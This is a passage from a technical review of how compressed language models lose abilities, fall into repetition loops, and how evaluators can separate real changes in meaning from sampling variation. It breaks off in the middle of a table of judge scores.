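### What more attempts can recover

Zhang and colleagues extended the idea of demotion from short answers to whole solutions. They deleted four of the 36 layers of Qwen3-4B-Instruct and sampled up to 64 attempts at each problem. The table shows pass@k, the share of problems with at least one correct solution in k attempts. HumanEval and MBPP are programming tests, and MATH-500 has harder mathematics problems than GSM8K.

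| Test | Pruned, 1 attempt | Pruned, 4 | Pruned, 16 | Pruned, 64 | Original, 1 greedy attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 49.0% | 72.9% | 85.2% | 91.2% | 88.1% |
| MATH-500 | 17.7% | 33.4% | 46.9% | 58.6% | 89.4% |
| HumanEval | 2.7% | 6.0% | 11.6% | 20.1% | 75.0% |
| MBPP | 6.6% | 15.2% | 25.3% | 35.0% | 80.5% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude from the GSM8K result that correct solutions are "demoted, not erased". The pruned model can still solve most of these problems. But it had 64 attempts at each problem and the original model had only one, and the original would also solve more problems with 64 attempts. The final column therefore can't show whether pruning has reduced the range of problems that the model can solve.

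Extra attempts also help on some problems more than others. If every GSM8K problem had a 49% chance of success on each attempt, four attempts would solve 93% of them. The actual figure was 72.9%, so the pruned model must solve some problems nearly every time and others rarely. On HumanEval, it solved far fewer problems in 64 attempts than the original did in one. If the pruned model can still write the missing programs, they have become much less likely. With nine layers removed, single-attempt accuracy was 1.1% on GSM8K and zero on both programming tests.

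In *Rethinking LLM Pruning via Test-Time Scaling*, Song and Zheng (2026) made this experiment fair by giving the original and pruned models the same number of attempts, 2,048 for each mathematics problem and usually 512 for each programming problem. They studied mixture-of-experts models and removed half of the experts, half of the feed-forward channels or half of the layers. Coverage is the share of problems a model solves at least once, expressed here as a percentage of the original model's share and averaged over two mathematics and two programming tests.

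| Half removed | Coverage kept, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | Coverage kept, GLM-4.7-Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 100.6% | 100.4% |
| Feed-forward channels | 48.4% | 18.8% |
| Layers | 9.4% | 5.4% |

Deleting experts left coverage intact even though GLM kept only 75.8% of its single-attempt accuracy, as we would expect from demotion. Deleting channels or layers left many problems unsolved after hundreds or thousands of attempts. The models missing half their experts were about the same size as those missing half their channels. However, deleting channels reduces the computation behind each prediction, while deleting experts hardly reduces it because each token uses only a few of them. The models with deleted layers were not matched to the others for size.

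A model is more likely to succeed by luck when it has many attempts. One of the tests, the AIME mathematics competition, has whole-number answers from 0 to 999, so random guessing would find the right answer at least once in 2,048 attempts on 87% of the problems. Real models don't guess at random, as the low coverage of some pruned models shows, but a single success on AIME is still weak evidence that a model can solve the problem. The programming results are more convincing because a program has to pass tests.

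Song and Zheng looked at 14 programming problems that Qwen3.6 had solved in every attempt. After pruning removed 30% of its feed-forward channels, the model succeeded in only 30% of its attempts, but it still solved every problem at least once.

Demotion can also be so severe that the answer is lost in practice. The original Qwen3.6 needed 20 attempts per problem to reach 90% of its AIME coverage, and the version without half of its experts needed 22 to reach the same level. The version without 80% of its experts needed 1,319 attempts and about 60 times as many tokens.

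### Abilities that pruning does remove

*The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers* (2024) considers two reasons why a model without its deeper layers might fail at reasoning. The layers may perform complicated computations, or the model may need them whenever it has to generate many tokens before answering. A calculation with a one-token answer can help distinguish between these explanations, because the model doesn't have to generate anything before the answer.

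Shrestha, Shrestha and colleagues (2026), in *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning*, gave models 200 such problems, for example (7 + 5) − 6, and checked whether the right digit was the most probable next token. The original Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct scored only about 60%, since it had to calculate without writing out any steps. Deleting a single layer near its middle greatly lowered both its accuracy and the probability of the right digit. Deleting a quarter of the layers from models of three families reduced their average accuracy to 29%. Errors that build up during generation can't explain these failures, because the test looked at only one token.

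The same weakness appears in longer answers that are otherwise well written. In one example, a pruned model has to work out how many eggs a farmer collects in a week from 32 chickens that each lay six eggs a day. It sets the problem up correctly but gets both multiplications wrong, writing that 32 × 6 is 364 (it is 192) and that 364 × 7 is 2,448 (it is 2,548). The correct total is 1,344.

Programs fail in a similar way. Deleting layer 23 of Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct sharply increased the number of programs with unbalanced brackets. One sample contains the line

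if arr[i] != arr[n - 1 - i):

where a round bracket closes a square one. The logic is sensible, but the program won't run. Shrestha and colleagues found that the text often remained fluent and free of excess repetition at the very layers where mathematics and programming scores collapsed, so repetition can't account for all the failures. Summaries of news articles, which depend less on exact symbols, held up much better.

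The arithmetic test does not completely rule out demotion. Shrestha and colleagues report only whether the right digit came first, so it may often have been second or third. But with only ten digits, a model ranking them at random would put the right one in its top three 30% of the time. For a calculation, a high rank means little unless the model can also distinguish the right digit from its neighbours. Wen and colleagues' median rank of 3.5 calls for some of the same caution when a question has few plausible answers.

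Some of Wen and colleagues' own results look more like a loss of information. Across Qwen3 models from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, the smaller ones lost at least as much on multiple choice as in open generation, relative to how far each score could fall. Only the 8B and 14B models clearly kept their ability to recognise answers while getting worse at writing them. Wen and colleagues suggest that larger models store the relevant information more redundantly. Size can't be the whole explanation, since Phi-3-mini is smaller than both and had a large gap between the two abilities.

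The results also vary by language. Ten samples recovered 59% of the pruned model's greedy failures in Swahili but only 12% in Bengali and Telugu. Bengali also had the highest recognition-only rate of the languages listed above, and one solved example barely narrowed its gap. So the pruned model could pick many Bengali answers from a list but seldom produced them, even with ten attempts. This is probably because the tokenizer splits Bengali words into many fragments. The model has to get every fragment right to write an answer, whereas multiple-choice scoring supplies them all.

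## Why do compressed models repeat themselves, and how is repetition measured?

When a compressed model can't produce the right answer, it often writes the same few words again and again. Vicuna-7B's text about a skiing trip ended this way at 50% compression, and so did many of the pruned reasoning model's unfinished solutions. These repetition loops are easy for a reader to recognise, but counting them in thousands of texts requires a measure, and the common measures sometimes give conflicting results.

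### Measuring repetition in a short text

The following text has 25 tokens if every word and every full stop counts as one:

We skied all day. It was great fun. It was great fun.

Most measures of repetition count n-grams, which are runs of n consecutive tokens. The n-gram repetition of a text is the share of its n-grams that duplicate an earlier one:

repetition = 1 − (number of different n-grams / number of all n-grams)

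The skiing text contains 22 runs of four tokens but only 9 distinct ones, so its 4-gram repetition is 1 − 9/22, or 59%. Distinct-2 is the number of distinct pairs of neighbouring tokens divided by the total number of pairs, here 9/24, or 0.38. A lower Distinct-2 means more repetition.

Self-BLEU uses BLEU, a machine translation score that measures how many of a sentence's n-grams also occur in reference sentences. Self-BLEU scores each sentence of a text against all the others and averages the results. The four identical sentences each score 1. The first sentence shares only its full stop with the rest and scores 0, so the average is 0.8.

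Lee, Park and colleagues (2026), in *FOCUS & RePAIR*, ask instead how much of a text a single n-gram accounts for. If an n-gram of N tokens occurs k times in a text of T tokens, its coverage is

coverage = k · N / T

"It was great fun." has five tokens and occurs four times in the 25-token text, so it covers 20 tokens, or 80%. Lee and colleagues try n-grams of 4 to 16 tokens and count a text as looping if any one of them covers at least 30% of it. The share of texts that loop is the coverage-based repetition rate, or CREP.

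Most of these scores get worse if the model simply continues the same loop for longer:

| Measure | Four repeats (25 tokens) | Eight repeats (45 tokens) |
|---|---|---|
| 4-gram repetition | 59% | 79% |
| Distinct-2 | 0.38 | 0.20 |
| Self-BLEU | 0.80 | 0.89 |
| Coverage | 80% | 89% |
| Counts as a loop for CREP | Yes | Yes |

Compressed models often stop earlier or later than their originals, so their answers can differ in length. For answers of varying length, Lee and colleagues use a corrected measure, EAD, which divides the number of different tokens in a text by the number expected from random draws of the same length.

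Ordinary prose also repeats itself a little. In real Wikipedia passages, Lee and colleagues found a 3-gram repetition of 2.6% and a 6-gram repetition of 0.2%. (They call this measure "unique n-gram", although a higher value means more repetition.) Unlike CREP, an average can't distinguish a model that repeats itself slightly in every text from one that writes nine normal texts and one endless loop.

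### How often the original model loops

Uncompressed models loop too, so a compressed model's loop rate means little without the original's. Lee and colleagues prompted a Llama model with 50-token excerpts from Wikipedia and had it write 200 more tokens for each. They did the same with two pruned versions, which they had fine-tuned on instruction data to repair some of the damage from pruning. They generated the sampled texts using top-p sampling with p = 0.9.

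| Model | Looping texts, sampling | Looping texts, greedy decoding |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 5.9% | 26.6% |
| Narrower layers, fine-tuned | 12.4% | 63.1% |
| Fewer layers, fine-tuned | 15.4% | 63.7% |

The pruned models looped 2.1 to 2.6 times as often as the original under the same decoding rule. The choice of rule had an even larger effect. With greedy decoding, the original looped more often than either pruned model did with sampling, so a comparison is only fair if both models use the same rule. The pruned models were also fine-tuned, while the original was not. Fine-tuning may have raised or lowered their loop rate, so the difference may not come from pruning alone.

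How often a model loops also depends on the prompts. Pipis, Garg and colleagues tested uncompressed reasoning models on AIME problems in *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* (2025). They count an answer as looping if the same run of 30 tokens occurs at least 20 times, which is a much stricter standard than CREP's. The skiing loop would have to continue for 125 tokens to meet it. Even so, a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model looped in 76% of its answers at low temperature, and a 32-billion-parameter version in 37%. Another 1.5-billion-parameter model looped on 51% of the hardest problems and 13% of the easiest.

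Removing even a small part of a model can add a surprising amount of repetition to these high baselines. In *When Fewer Layers Break More Chains*, Wang, Lyu and colleagues (2025) removed one or two layers from two reasoning models, choosing either those with the lowest Block Influence or those at the end of the stack. They also tried merging layers into their neighbours. They define a loop as Pipis and colleagues do, but require only ten occurrences.

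| Change to the model | Looping answers, s1.1-7B | Looping answers, Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 10% |
| 1 layer removed, lowest Block Influence | 83% | 40% |
| 2 layers removed, lowest Block Influence | 87% | 100% |
| 1 layer removed from the end | 97% | 53% |
| 2 layers removed from the end | 63% | 87% |
| 1 layer merged | 77% | 3% |
| 2 layers merged | 100% | 10% |

Removing just one of Qwen3-8B's 36 layers, the one with the lowest Block Influence, quadrupled its loop rate. Merging layers in the same model did not increase the rate. The percentages are all consistent with counts out of 30, so a difference of one or two answers between methods is too small to be meaningful, but most of the increases are far larger than that.

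Wang and colleagues also computed Self-BLEU, which sometimes contradicts the loop rate. Without its last layer, s1.1-7B looped on 97% of its answers, yet its Self-BLEU was 0.52, compared with 0.69 for the original, and a lower score indicates more varied text. One possible reason is that a loop without full stops counts as a single long sentence, which leaves few others for it to resemble. Counting exact repeats also misses cases where a model repeats the same argument in slightly different words. Wang and colleagues call these logical loops and found some by reading the answers.

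### Getting into a loop

*Repetitions are not all alike* summarises earlier research in which models repeated themselves when they were uncertain about the next token, and smaller models did so more often than larger ones. Pipis and colleagues suggest how uncertainty could lead to a loop.

Suppose that at some point in a proof, the training texts continue with the correct next step 70% of the time and restate an earlier fact 30% of the time. If a model can't distinguish the correct step from four other plausible ones, training teaches it to split the 70% evenly among the five, giving each 14%. The restatement is easy to learn and keeps its 30%, so it becomes the most probable continuation. Greedy decoding picks the restatement, which leaves the model in much the same situation, so it picks the restatement again.

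Pipis and colleagues built a path-finding puzzle with these proportions and trained small transformers on it. The models looped at low temperature, as predicted. They also took a real answer from a 1.5B model, cut it off just before the final loop, and gave it to the model's larger teacher. With greedy decoding, the teacher made progress instead of looping.

Pruning might have the same effect if it blurs distinctions that the original model could make. None of these models was pruned, so this is a conjecture, but it would explain why removing a single layer causes so many loops on difficult math problems.

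### Staying in it

Lee and colleagues describe looping with two probabilities. The entry risk R is the chance that a text of a given length reaches a loop at all. The persistence ρ is the chance that the next token continues the loop once the text is in one. If a text has to stay in the loop for ℓ tokens in a row before it counts as looping, then

P(looping text) ≤ R · ρ^ℓ

where ρ is the highest persistence at any point in the loop. In a text of 200 tokens, a loop has to cover 60 tokens to reach the 30% threshold, so ℓ is probably around 50. With a persistence of 0.95, the chance of staying that long is 0.95⁵⁰, or 0.08. With a persistence of 0.99, it is 0.99⁵⁰, or 0.61.

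Raising persistence by four points thus makes a long loop about eight times as likely, whereas doubling the entry risk only doubles the limit. The true probability can exceed this limit because the formula assumes each text has only one chance to loop, but a text that leaves one loop can enter another.

Persistence depends on how much probability is left for tokens that lead out of the loop. With top-p sampling, only tokens in the nucleus (the smallest set whose probabilities add up to at least p) can be chosen. Let a be the total probability of the nucleus tokens that continue the loop, and e the total for those that leave it, which Lee and colleagues call the escape mass. Then

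ρ = a / (a + e)

For example, suppose p is 0.9, the token that continues the loop has a probability of 0.85, one token that leaves the loop has 0.08, and many others share the remaining 0.07. The nucleus contains the first two tokens, so ρ is 0.85/0.93, or about 0.91. If the looping token's probability rises to 0.9, the nucleus contains only that token. The escape mass is then zero, and the model can't leave the loop at that position, even though the other tokens still have a total probability of 0.1.

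*Learning to Break the Loop* (2022) found that each repetition of a token almost always raises the probability that a model will repeat it again. Models probably learn this from ordinary writing. *Understanding In-Context Learning from Repetitions* (2023) counted words in 5.7 billion tokens of Wikipedia and found that the more often a word has appeared in a passage, the more likely it is to appear again. For example, an article that has mentioned a cemetery three times will probably mention it a fourth time. When Lee and colleagues repeatedly fed a model the same sentence about a cemetery, the probabilities of its tokens quickly rose close to 1 and levelled off.

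Greedy decoding makes loops even harder to escape because it continues them whenever the looping token ranks first, even if that token's probability is only 0.4. This helps explain why loop rates are much higher with greedy decoding.

According to Lee and colleagues, pruning worsens both probabilities. A pruned model gives more probability to tokens that were very unlikely under the original. Some of these tokens enter the nucleus, where sampling can pick them and start a loop. Pruning can also make one of several almost equally likely good continuations much more likely than the others, which removes alternatives that would have led out of the loop. This explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is indirect. Lee and colleagues measured persistence in pruned models that they had trained in different ways, so their results don't show how much pruning increased it.

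### Changing two tokens at the start of a loop

If a loop depends on a few choices at its beginning, changing those choices should prevent it. Lee and colleagues generated 1,000 texts with the original model. In each text that looped, they replaced the first two tokens of the loop, choosing only from the model's top two candidates at each position, and had the model regenerate the rest.

| Decoding | Looping texts before | Looping texts after |
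|---|---|---|
| Sampling | 5.9% | 0.7% |
| Greedy | 26.6% | 10.8% |

The sampling result doesn't show whether replacing the two tokens helped, because there was no control group that repeated the sampling but kept the tokens. Sampled text comes out differently every time, so many of these loops would have disappeared if the model had written the continuation again without any replacement. The original model loops in only 5.9% of sampled texts, and about 12% of the corrected texts looped again (0.7 out of 5.9).

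The greedy result is much stronger evidence, because greedy decoding would have reproduced the same loop if the text had not been changed. Changing two tokens prevented 59% of the loops. The other 41% of the corrected texts still looped, well above the model's usual rate of 26.6%, so some passages seem prone to loops whatever their exact wording.

Both results come from the unpruned model. They show that small differences at the start of a loop can determine whether it happens. Pruning causes many small differences, but the results don't show that loops in pruned models are equally easy to prevent.

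### When more pruning means less repetition

Zhang and colleagues tested whether repetition keeps rising as a model loses more layers. They deleted layers from Qwen3-4B-Instruct in order of Block Influence, from none to all 36, and gave each version the same 192 prompts on mathematics, programming and general topics. Their detector checks for a pattern of one to ten tokens that repeats until the end of the output.

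| Layers removed | Looping outputs | Typical text |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 12 | Rises with each cut, 84% at 9 layers | Normal at first, then loops such as "step step step" |
| About 13 to 34 | Falls sharply | Unrelated words, code fragments and symbols |
| 35 or 36 | 100% | A single token repeated |

After about 13 layers had been removed, the loop rate fell because the text had become incoherent. To loop, a model must be able to copy a phrase from its context, and these versions no longer could. Distinct-2 was equally misleading, because it fell while the loops were increasing and then rose again towards the value for random text, which contains hardly any repeated pairs. Judging by these two scores alone, a reader could easily conclude that a model without 20 layers writes better than one without nine.

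The detector tests only patterns of up to ten tokens, so it would miss a 15-token sentence that repeats word for word. The true loop rate in the first stage may therefore be higher than 84%.

Changing the decoding settings can also reduce repetition without improving the model. A repetition penalty lowers the probability of tokens that have already appeared. Wang and colleagues tried this on versions of Qwen3-8B with one layer removed or merged. When these models could write up to 8,192 tokens of working, they solved 47.8% of AIME problems without a penalty and 12.2% with the strongest one. A mild penalty on frequent tokens lowered accuracy from 43.3% to 15.6%. Mathematical working has to reuse the same numbers and symbols, and these penalties discourage that reuse as well as loops.

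Raising the temperature did not fix the models either. Accuracy was highest at temperatures between 0.7 and 1.0, but still well below the original model's, and it dropped to almost zero at 2.0 and above.

### Why loops score well

Loops also distort probability-based measures. Zhang and colleagues let a pruned Qwen3-4B-Instruct generate text freely, then computed the original model's probabilities for the same text. They averaged the results separately for tokens inside loops and for ordinary tokens.

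| Average per token | Inside loops | Ordinary text |
|---|---|---|
| Negative log-probability under the original model | 0.00003 | 0.68 |
| Jensen-Shannon divergence between the two models | 0.0014 | 0.051 |

A negative log-probability of 0.00003 corresponds to a probability of 99.997%, while 0.68 corresponds to about 51%. Once the pruned model has produced a loop, the original model assigns almost all of its probability to continuing it. The two models' predictions agree about 35 times more closely in the loop than in ordinary text.

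The original model's perplexity on a compressed model's answers can therefore improve when the compressed model loops. Suppose an answer consists of 100 ordinary tokens followed by 900 tokens of a loop. With the averages above, its perplexity is 1.07, compared with 1.97 for an answer without a loop, and its average divergence is one eighth as large. The looping answer appears both more natural and more faithful to the original, and its scores improve as the loop continues. Rasymas and Kvedaras found that this kind of perplexity tracked quality, but their compressed models were presumably not looping much.

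Zhang and colleagues retrained a pruned model on its own outputs. Early in training, 55–75% of the outputs ended in loops, yet the training loss, which measured the distance from the original model, was at its lowest. The loss rose to its normal level only around step 80, as the loops became less common, so anyone watching the loss alone would have thought the model was getting worse.

Divergence on a fixed text doesn't have this problem, because a normal test text contains no loops, but that also means it can't measure how often a model loops. For generated text, the evaluator can cut each output where the loop begins, score the part before it, and report the loop rate separately. A very high negative log-probability under the original model would also be a useful warning, since it should indicate incoherent text, which repetition measures miss.

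These figures also suggest that pruning probably affects how often a model enters a loop and whether it continues through the first few repetitions, before the pattern becomes self-sustaining. If the original model would continue an established loop with near certainty, pruning can hardly make that loop more persistent. The measurements are somewhat biased toward this conclusion, since they include only loops that continued for a long time.

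### Loops and lost accuracy

A method that doesn't make the model smaller can also cause loops in almost every answer. Activation sparsity keeps all the weights but skips part of the computation for each token, usually where the intermediate values are close to zero. In *Batch-wise Adaptive Pruning*, Kim, Takashiro and colleagues (2026) tested TEAL, an existing method of this kind, on four reasoning models with a target of skipping half the computation. They processed four problems at a time and counted an answer as looping if at least 80% of its word 4-grams were repeats.

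With TEAL, between 96.4% and 99.2% of the answers to MATH-500 problems looped. In one, the model had to find the probability that the product of two dice is a multiple of 5. It reached the correct value, 11/36, but never gave it as its final answer. It wrote "Wait, 11/36" over and over until it hit the length limit, after 28,560 characters.

The cause was a mismatch in TEAL's method, not the 50% target. TEAL skips values below a threshold that it sets in advance using single texts. When four problems share one decision about what to skip, TEAL applies that threshold to averaged values, which it no longer fits. On five reasoning tests, one of the models averaged 72.7% accuracy in its original form, 68.3% with TEAL on one problem at a time, and 14.3% with TEAL on four at a time. Kim and colleagues avoid the problem by always keeping a fixed number of the most active neurons, and with their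 method, answers looped in only 2.2–7.4% of cases.

This did not show up in short tests. With the same 50% target, TEAL's average score on six mostly multiple-choice benchmarks stayed within 1.6 points of the original's for all four models.

Loops are a poor guide to accuracy, though. With the method Kim and colleagues propose, an 8B Llama reasoning model solved 38.8% of MATH-500 problems, compared with 91.0% for the original, but only 3.8% of its answers looped. Nearly all the lost accuracy must have come from answers that failed in some other way. Similarly, when Shrestha and colleagues removed single layers, the model's arithmetic suffered but its text stayed fluent.

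Repetition can also rise without a matching drop in task scores. When Shrestha and colleagues removed layer 24 from Mistral-7B, 4-gram repetition and Self-BLEU rose steeply, but scores on mathematics, programming and summaries did not fall correspondingly. The model gave a valid answer and then kept rambling. Something similar must have happened in some of the TEAL answers. For one 7B model, 96.8% of the answers looped and 11.2% were correct, so at least 8% were correct and also looped.

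Whether a loop lowers accuracy therefore depends partly on when it starts. Mistral began repeating itself after it had answered, while the model with the dice problem began after finding the value but before giving it as its answer. Only the first response counts as correct, although a user would have to deal with the endless text in both cases.

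## How can a change of meaning be told apart from ordinary sampling variation?

Two answers sampled from the original model on the same prompt usually differ in wording and often in content. To attribute a change of meaning to compression, an evaluator has to show that the compressed model's answers differ from the original's more than the original's answers differ from one another.

### Where two greedy texts part

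Greedy decoding avoids sampling variation in principle, because the original model should produce the same text every time. In *Divergent Token Metrics*, Deiseroth, Meuer and colleagues (2023) proposed recording the first divergent token, where the two models' greedy outputs first differ. The original model continues a prompt, and the evaluator then runs the compressed model over that text with teacher forcing to find the first position where its top choice differs from the token in the text. Both models would have generated the same tokens up to that position, so this single pass finds the same point as free generation would.

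The same pass gives the number of token flips over the whole continuation. This number has an upper limit that depends on the compressed model's perplexity on the original's greedy text. A token that is not the model's first choice has a probability of at most one half, so it adds at least log 2 to the total negative log-probability. For a continuation of N tokens,

flipped tokens ≤ N · log(PPL) / log 2

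For example, if the perplexity is 1.1 on 100 tokens, at most 13 of them can have flipped. A high perplexity doesn't prove that any flipped, because the original may have been just as uncertain about its own text.

Deiseroth and colleagues used the first divergent token to decide which parts of Llama-2 models to prune. With it, they could tell whether the smallest weights or random ones had been deleted, while perplexity was no better than guessing. They removed more than 90% of the weights from 40 of the 13B model's 160 attention components, with some retraining between cuts.

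Even a low flip rate soon makes two texts diverge. If each token has a 1% chance of flipping, independently of the others, the chance that a 200-token text stays identical is 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 0.13. About half of all texts will have diverged by token 69. At a flip rate of 5%, almost no 200-token text would stay identical.

Real flips cluster where the original model was nearly undecided, and some prompts lead to many more such positions than others, so flips are not independent. If half of the prompts produce no flips and the other half produce them at a rate of 2%, the average is still 1%, but now 51% of the 200-token texts stay identical. Counting the identical texts is therefore safer than calculating their number from an average flip rate.

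The position of the first difference is also a poor guide to whether the meaning changed. "The rover landed in February 2021" and "In February 2021, the rover landed" differ from the first word but mean the same thing. Two other answers might match for 150 tokens and then give different dates.

Greedy decoding isn't perfectly repeatable either. Computers round the results of additions, so a sum can depend on the order of its terms. On a busy server, that order depends on how many other requests the model is processing. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which 1,000 greedy runs of the same prompt through a 235-billion-parameter Qwen model produced 80 different texts.

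In *When LLMs Get Significantly Worse*, Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026) ran an unchanged Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct twice on about 25,000 benchmark questions, and 1.3% of the answers flipped. When they switched to other software, fewer GPUs or an older type of GPU, 2.4–2.8% flipped. A compressed model that flips 2% of its answers may therefore have changed no more than the original does when run on different hardware or software. Running both models on the same hardware and software reduces this variation.

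### The original model's own variation

When text is sampled, the evaluator has to measure the sampling baseline, which is how much the original model's outputs differ between random seeds. The evaluator draws several answers to each prompt from the original and compares them with each other, then compares them with the compressed model's answers in the same way.

Suppose a reader judges whether pairs of answers make the same main point. They do in 70% of pairs when both answers come from the original model, and in 62% when one comes from the original and the other from the compressed model. Reporting only that 38% of the compressed model's answers have a different meaning would be true but misleading, because the original's own answers differ from each other in 30% of pairs. Only the remaining 8 percentage points are evidence of drift.

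It also helps to compare the compressed model's answers with each other. If they make the same point in 95% of pairs, the model has lost much of the original's variety, even if the original might have given each answer. Both models need the same temperature and top-p settings.

### Sharing the random numbers

An evaluator can remove most of the variation due to sampling by using the same random numbers for both models. Many sampling programs add a random number from the Gumbel distribution to each token's log-probability and pick the token with the highest sum, which selects each token with its correct probability. When the models share these numbers, any remaining difference at a position comes from their probabilities. Two identical models would always pick the same token, apart from rounding errors.

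Paired draws from two different models can't always agree. The chance that both models pick a given token is at most the lower of the two probabilities they give it. Over the whole vocabulary, these limits add up to 1 minus the total variation, so the total variation is the lowest possible rate of disagreement. *Coupling without Communication and Drafter-Invariant Speculative Decoding* (Daliri, Musco and Suresh, 2024) shows how close shared Gumbel numbers come to this minimum.

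One of their examples has three tokens. The first model gives them probabilities of 1/2, 1/2 and 0, and the second gives each of them 1/3, so the total variation is 1/3. Independent draws agree a third of the time, while draws with shared Gumbel numbers agree two thirds of the time, the highest rate possible. In general, the rate of agreement is at least

(1 − TV) / (1 + TV)

A total variation of 0.10 thus means that between 10% and 18% of paired draws disagree.

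When two models generate text freely, using the same random numbers for both works only until their texts diverge, because the numbers then no longer line up with the same words. Karvonen and colleagues avoid this by feeding the finished text into a trusted copy of the model with the same seed and checking which token the copy would have picked at each position. More than 98% of tokens matched when the model was unchanged. The method could identify a model with 4-bit weights almost perfectly within 300 tokens. Detecting a smaller change, storing attention's intermediate values in 8 bits, typically took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens.

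Shared random numbers also make score comparisons more precise. If both models tend to succeed and fail on the same draws, the difference between their scores varies less. In *Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation*, Corvelo Benz, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025) needed 40% fewer samples to compare Llama models of 1 and 3 billion parameters on computer science questions, and up to 75% fewer for more similar models. They found essentially no benefit when the models were very different, so the method should help most with lightly compressed models, whose drift is also hardest to detect.

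### Comparing whole sets of answers

A two-sample test checks whether two sets of texts could plausibly have come from the same distribution. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, developed one for customers who suspect that a provider has altered a model. It requires only the texts and a kernel, a function that scores how similar two texts are. The distance between the models, called the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), is

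MMD = (average similarity within set 1) + (average similarity within set 2) − 2 · (average similarity between the sets)

Their preferred kernel counts the positions at which two texts have the same token. Suppose the original model writes "the sky is blue" and "the sky looks blue", and the compressed model writes "the sky is grey" and "the sky looks grey". Each model's two texts match at three positions. Texts from different models match at 2.5 positions on average, so the distance is 3 + 3 − 2 × 2.5 = 1.

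To judge whether a distance of 1 is large, the evaluator shuffles the texts between the two sets and recomputes the distance. There are only three ways to divide four texts into two pairs, and the split that separates "is" from "looks" also gives a distance of 1. Since an arbitrary split can produce a difference as large as the one between the models, four texts are too few to rule out sampling variation, even though the colour of the sky changed in both of the compressed model's texts.

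Gao and colleagues drew 10 samples of up to 50 tokens for each of 25 prompts and allowed a false alarm rate of 5%. Across several kinds of quantization and watermarking, the test detected altered models a median of 77.4% of the time. In the summer of 2024, they tested 31 commercial services offering Llama models and flagged 11.

The kernel determines which differences count. A kernel that records only whether an answer is correct turns the procedure into a test of accuracy. A kernel that checks only whether two texts are identical would eventually detect any change, but it would need an enormous number of samples because long sampled texts are almost never identical. The position-matching kernel is a compromise, but one extra word at the start shifts every later word out of place.

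None of these kernels measures meaning, so a model that switched to British spelling would fail the test if it wrote enough text. Almost any compressed model would also fail, because its probabilities are never exactly the original's. For compression, the size of the distance is therefore more useful than whether the model passes. In Gao and colleagues' audit, one provider's version of Llama-3 8B was about as far from Meta's published model as GPT-3.5 Turbo was. The distance was only a moderate guide to differences in programming accuracy, explaining 39% of their variation.

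In *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) look for prompts at which the model's top two tokens are almost tied. They send each candidate prompt three times at the lowest temperature and keep those that produce more than one first token. A tiny change to the model can break such a tie, so sending the same prompts again later reveals a change at about a thirtieth of the cost of earlier tests that also use only the output. But these are the prompts most sensitive to change, so the method can't show how often a user would notice a change.

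*API-TAIL* (2026) examines legitimate differences in how providers run a model, such as temperature, repetition penalties and added instructions, which all change the text. When the researchers adjusted the MMD test to tolerate these differences, it lost all power to detect a provider that secretly answered 10% of 200 requests with another model.

Their own method scores how improbable each answer is under the original model, relative to what is typical of that model's own text. It then finds the temperature that best fits the whole batch and counts the answers that remain extreme. The method detected the 10% substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings, but never detected it in one of the others. A compressed model that answers most prompts normally and a few very strangely might leave a similar pattern. However, the experiments substituted different models, not compressed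 ones, and the method would probably miss loops, because the original model assigns them such high probability.

### When one word reverses the meaning

None of this shows whether a difference matters to a reader. Suppose the original model writes "The bridge is safe for heavy trucks" and the compressed model writes "The bridge is not safe for heavy trucks". A good measure of meaning should rate these sentences as further apart than the first sentence and its paraphrase "Large lorries can cross it without danger". The table shows how the common measures would handle both pairs. The word overlap figures are exact, and the other entries are what we would expect from each method's design.

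| Measure | With "not" added | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|
| Word overlap | 93% | 0% |
| BERTScore | Very similar | Fairly similar |
| MAUVE | Cannot score a single pair | Cannot score a single pair |
| Two-way entailment | Contradiction | Same meaning |
| Claim-by-claim checking | Claim contradicted | Claim supported |
| Judge, asked which is better | Possibly a tie | Possibly a tie |
| Judge, asked if the meaning is the same | No | Yes |

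Word overlap wrongly rates the negated sentence as closer to the original than the paraphrase. The negated sentence contains all seven words of the original and adds only one, while the paraphrase shares none of them. Changing "1932" to "1952" in a long answer would also lower the overlap only slightly.

BERTScore replaces each word with a vector that a language model computes from the word's context. It matches every word to the most similar one in the other text and averages the similarities. This gives the paraphrase credit for using "lorries" instead of "trucks". But seven of the eight words in the negated sentence still have a near-perfect match, so the average stays high. Comparing one vector per sentence also gives the negated sentence a high score, because the two sentences are about the same subject.

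MAUVE compares two large collections of texts by turning each text into a vector, grouping the vectors into clusters and comparing how the two collections are distributed across the clusters. It can show that a compressed model's answers have become blander or go off topic more often. However, a sentence and its negation will probably fall in the same cluster. If MAUVE is computed on the answers alone, shuffling them among the prompts also leaves the score unchanged.

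Entailment classifiers are much better suited to this problem. They label whether one text follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Two texts mean the same if each follows from the other, but if only one follows, it is the less specific of the two. Checking both directions would have shown that the pruned model's date for the Azores was vaguer, whereas Wen and colleagues' scoring counted it as wrong.

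An evaluator can also combine entailment with a sampling baseline by drawing ten answers from each model, grouping those that imply each other, and comparing how often each meaning occurs. If the original calls a bridge safe in nine of its ten answers and the compressed model does so in five, the meaning has changed, however the answers are worded.

A long answer can be right in one sentence and wrong in the next, so claim-by-claim checking splits it into separate statements and looks for support for each one in the original's answer or a reference work. The check has to run in both directions, because checking only the compressed model's claims misses omissions. LoRAP's pep talk contained hardly any factual claims, so checking those would find few errors, but checking the original's claims against it would show that the rovers, the agency and the landing date were missing. The method also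 depends on another model to extract the claims correctly, and that model can make similar mistakes, such as dropping a "not".

A language model can judge any of these comparisons, but the result depends on its instructions. A model instructed to pick the better answer about the bridge has no basis for choosing if it lacks the relevant facts, but it can easily judge whether the two answers mean the same thing.

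### What judges have found in compressed models

Dutta and colleagues used GPT-4 to score quantized models on MT-Bench, which has 80 questions, each with a follow-up. Scores are out of ten.

| Model | Original | Lowest quantized version | Highest quantized version |
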